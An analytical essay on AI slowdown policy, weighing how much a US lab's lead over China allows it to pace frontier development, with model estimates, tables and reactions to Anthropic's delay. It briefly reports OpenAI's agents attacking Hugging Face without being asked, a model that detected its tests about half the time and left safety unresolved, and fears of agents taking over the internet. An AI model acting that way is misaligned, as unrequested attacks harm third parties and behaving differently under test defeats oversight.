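A developer that is ahead can slow down to test its models for longer and still be first. A follower that slows down falls further behind without delaying the leader's most dangerous models. Whoever loses a lead therefore loses most of their power to decide how carefully the most advanced models are developed.

On the simplest estimate, a leader that slows down can take extra time equal to its lead before the follower catches up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and drops to half speed while the follower keeps its pace. The follower catches up after 12 months, in which the leader has made 6 months' worth of progress at its old speed. If the leader drops to three-quarter speed instead, the follower catches up after 24 months, and the leader has made 18 months' worth of progress. In both cases, the leader has taken six months longer than it would have at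 full speed.

### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed using America's lead to make AI safer, an approach he called pacing the frontier. Companies would still train models, but they would take long enough to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

He was worried by the speed-up in AI research and by the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Today's models are good enough to study, and he believes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

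His plan starts with evaluators inside each company. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The second step is limited because, as Kumari describes, Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead.

That limit is hard to reconcile with an extra year or two. In November Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks tighter chip controls and better security could widen the lead over three to five years, but a wider lead would come too late if the danger is as close as he fears.

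The limit also depends on how bad it would be to come second, since a government that feared this less could slow down for longer. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei doesn't fully support his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

### How slowly a leader can go

The simple estimate is too pessimistic if the follower relies on copying, because a slower leader gives it less to copy. In Gan's model, a leader never loses its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. Copying stops helping once the follower catches up, so it could overtake only through its own research.

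In the earlier invented example, the leader gained 2 points a month, while a follower 12 points behind gained 0.4 from its own research and 1.6 from imitation. If the leader slowed to 1 point a month, the gap would shrink towards 4.5 points and then hold, because at that distance the follower would gain only 0.6 points a month from imitation. The leader could stay ahead at half speed indefinitely. But if it later had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about 7 months, instead of the 12 it would have needed from 12 points behind. Slowing down therefore uses up time the leader might need in an emergency, even if it keeps the lead.

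Gan estimates that the leader could stay ahead while using only 0.86% of its compute for research on more capable models. Gan assumes that, at the same level of capability, the follower's research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. In Gan's model, doubling research speed takes four times the compute, so matching the follower's speed takes 0.131², or 1.7%, of the compute the leader uses for research at full speed. Full-speed research uses half of the leader's total compute, so the leader needs only 0.86% of the total.

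The figure rises quickly if the follower's own research is stronger:

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's full speed | Share of compute the leader must spend on research to stay ahead |
|---|---|
| 13% | 0.9% |
| 27% | 4% |
| 42% | 9% |
| 71% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% (no room to slow down) |

These figures also depend on how much extra compute speeds up research. If doubling compute doubled the speed of research, the leader would need about 6.5% in the first row. The 0.86% is best read as the result for a follower that can do very little without copying, and nobody knows whether China is one.

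Staying ahead also isn't the same as being safe. Gan assumes that at full speed the leader's AI has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure, and that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe while the follower races:

| What the leader does | If the danger ends when one country finishes | If both countries continue to the end |
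|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of its compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Spends 0.85% on research and 5% on safety | 72% | 72% |

The last row shows the slowest the leader can go and still finish first. With a six-month lead, it can add 29 months to its development time, from 18 months to 47. But the risk is barely lower than in a race, because the follower has more time to cause a disaster of its own. In every other row, the result depends heavily on whether the winner can also make the loser's AI safe. The percentages are only as reliable as the assumed 75%, but the comparison between rows suggests that a pause achieves little unless the leader uses it for safety research.

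### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis considers two ways the United States might slow down without an agreement with China. One is to restrict what companies put into research, for instance by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a sizable part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute. A company that gives up a large share of its chips therefore loses less ground than one might think.

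By a rough check against the Institute for Progress figures, ChinaTalk's conclusion holds for moderate limits on American research compute but perhaps not for severe ones. Each halving of that compute would shorten the 13-month lead it provides by 3.25 months. With half its research compute, the United States would be 9.75 months ahead before any distillation. About 3 months of that lead would remain if distillation always gains China 6.5 months, or about 5 if it always halves the lead. With a quarter of its research compute, the United States would keep a lead of between zero and about 3 months.

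The other way to use a lead is to test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk argues that this would preserve the true gap and might widen it, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American releases. If American companies released each model six months later, Chinese ones would have to learn from models six months older.

A delay also stops some copying that other defences don't. American companies now hide their models' reasoning, but a customer who uses Claude to write software can still see each file it edits and each test it runs. A follower can train on those actions, then use the tests to check its own model's work. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers seem to have copied coding ability most, and it is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

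Recent experience only partly supports this argument. Anthropic never put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, but by August Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at hacking. Z.ai could have learned from other American models, including Claude Fable 5, which went on sale in June, so the delay may have been too short or too limited to matter. This case suggests that one company's delay achieves little while its competitors keep releasing models.

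If American companies waited an extra six months to release their models, Chinese models might at first trail the best public American ones by only about a month. The true gap would be unchanged, but China would look almost level to customers and politicians, and the pressure to end the delay would grow.

A company that holds back a release can keep improving the model and using it for research, so holding back isn't pacing, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. AI Futures Project has proposed nearly the reverse, which is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public could then have a model before its developer used it to build the next one.

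### Compute instead of months

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is in compute. With about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, a leading American company could match its rival's research using about 29% of the compute available for research, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it instead used twice as much compute for research as its rival, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's, and its lead could still grow.

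Gan's minimum research share of 0.86% assumes a follower whose own research is equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. Putting Parrack's 29% into the same formula raises the minimum to about 14%. That leaves the leader much less room, but it could still cut its research compute by more than two-thirds without being overtaken.

One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute, but America has enough for several companies to each match a pooled project. A more serious objection is that export controls might fail. If the Chinese company doubled its compute, the American one would need 57% of its research compute to keep up.

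The United States might also lose its lead by accident. If it did, having more AI workers would still help with most work, but not with tasks that only the newest model can do, such as the simulated break-in that GPT-6 Astra always completed and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Most safety rules would use up very little of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety campaigners' concrete demands would reduce US progress by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold US advantage in compute. The estimate is informal, but testing and reporting would plainly use up much less of the lead than a pause.

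### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until it could better detect misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though it could use the model for safety research immediately.

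Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to impose a 60-to-90-day waiting period on all frontier companies, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the waiting period to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

The six-week delay will probably make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median effect of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Pre-training is only one stage, and Anthropic's researchers can keep working on everything else.

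The waiting periods would do more, since they affect every new model. By the same estimate, a permanent 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Even the longest of these delays is well short of Amodei's extra year.

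A waiting period could backfire if only the leader observed it. In Gan's model, a rule that makes the leader do research with older models cuts the risk posed by the leader's AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the total risk from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most in the final months, when its AI is most dangerous, which lets a racing follower draw close then. Limits on research compute avoid this because they spread the delay over the whole period.

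The measures may also hurt Anthropic more than they help safety. If the next flagship model goes on sale six weeks late, the company could lose six weeks of revenue from it to delay dangerous capabilities by a few days. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, although Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds were due to buy them the same day.

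### What could go wrong

A slowdown is most dangerous if the follower can steal what it hasn't built, which is why Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory". But the risk of theft is also a reason to slow down. If American companies race ahead with weak security, China might steal their most capable models almost immediately. A company that slows its research and uses the time to improve its security could end up with a larger real lead.

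A leader that can't see its rival's unreleased models may also slow down for longer than its lead allows. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China were about to take over, but the US government would have to notice in time. ChinaTalk's evidence that Chinese companies release their models quickly makes a large hidden programme less likely at present. Those companies would have more reason to hide their progress if the United States set its pace by what they released.

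Progress at home is hard to see too. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real. Evaluators inside the company could check future delays, but companies haven't given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

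Companies can also prepare to speed up later while appearing to slow down. The AI Futures Project warns that during a pause they could generate training data for later use, and that their staff would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Once the pause ended, the companies would make up some of the lost time.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that would be easier to measure. It is based partly on perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this would probably help, but less than other limits, because developers could game the number. Pachocki concedes that it would miss improvements made after pre-training.

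Extra time for testing doesn't guarantee an answer about whether a model is safe, either. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI held back work on Astra to run more tests. The model detected about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and the company released it anyway.

Critics also suspect that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that large companies can afford lawyers to shape the rules and shut others out. Fist and colleagues share part of this concern. They say any policy should avoid concentrating power in a few companies or putting cautious ones at a disadvantage.

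Unlike an equal slowdown, which favours the leader, a common ceiling on capability works against it, because the leader has to stop there while the others catch up. Amodei's waiting period would also burden the leader most if it covered only models that advance the frontier. His proposals are therefore less self-serving than a call for an equal slowdown would be, though Anthropic could still gain from rules that small competitors struggle to meet.

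### How much room each rival leaves

A leading company whose rival is under the same government can delay on its own for weeks, or perhaps a couple of months, without losing its lead. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter saying that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down on their own (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all supported Amodei's September essay. But competition law makes it hard for their companies to act together without the government, and President Trump opposes a slowdown.

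If the government did impose a limit, domestic rivalry would no longer restrict how far companies could slow down. In Gan's model, companies with no foreign rival would do best to put 0.06% of their compute into research, which would cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If a foreign rival were racing them, that share would lose them the lead in under 14 months. The best fixed share would then be 2.5%, with still only the usual 5% of compute going to safety, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. Most of the difference comes from having a rival that the government can't regulate.

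A leader whose rival is a foreign government can probably gain about a year by slowing down. The AI Futures Project expects a purely domestic slowdown to gain "at most a year or so", while international agreements could provide years or even decades. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about whether a year is enough. That depends mostly on how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe, which can't be determined from the size of the American lead. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek a deal with China, and resume as slowly as it safely can if China refuses.

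A slowdown at the frontier gives defenders more time against open-weight models, at least if those models' developers rely on copying. The developers would take longer to reach the leader's present level, so criminals would get today's most dangerous abilities later. New dangerous abilities would also appear more slowly at the frontier. MTS Live's *America First* suggests that slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere, but describes this as speculation.

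To get the full benefit, the leader has to slow down before an open model reaches a dangerous level, while defenders can still use the delay to repair their software.
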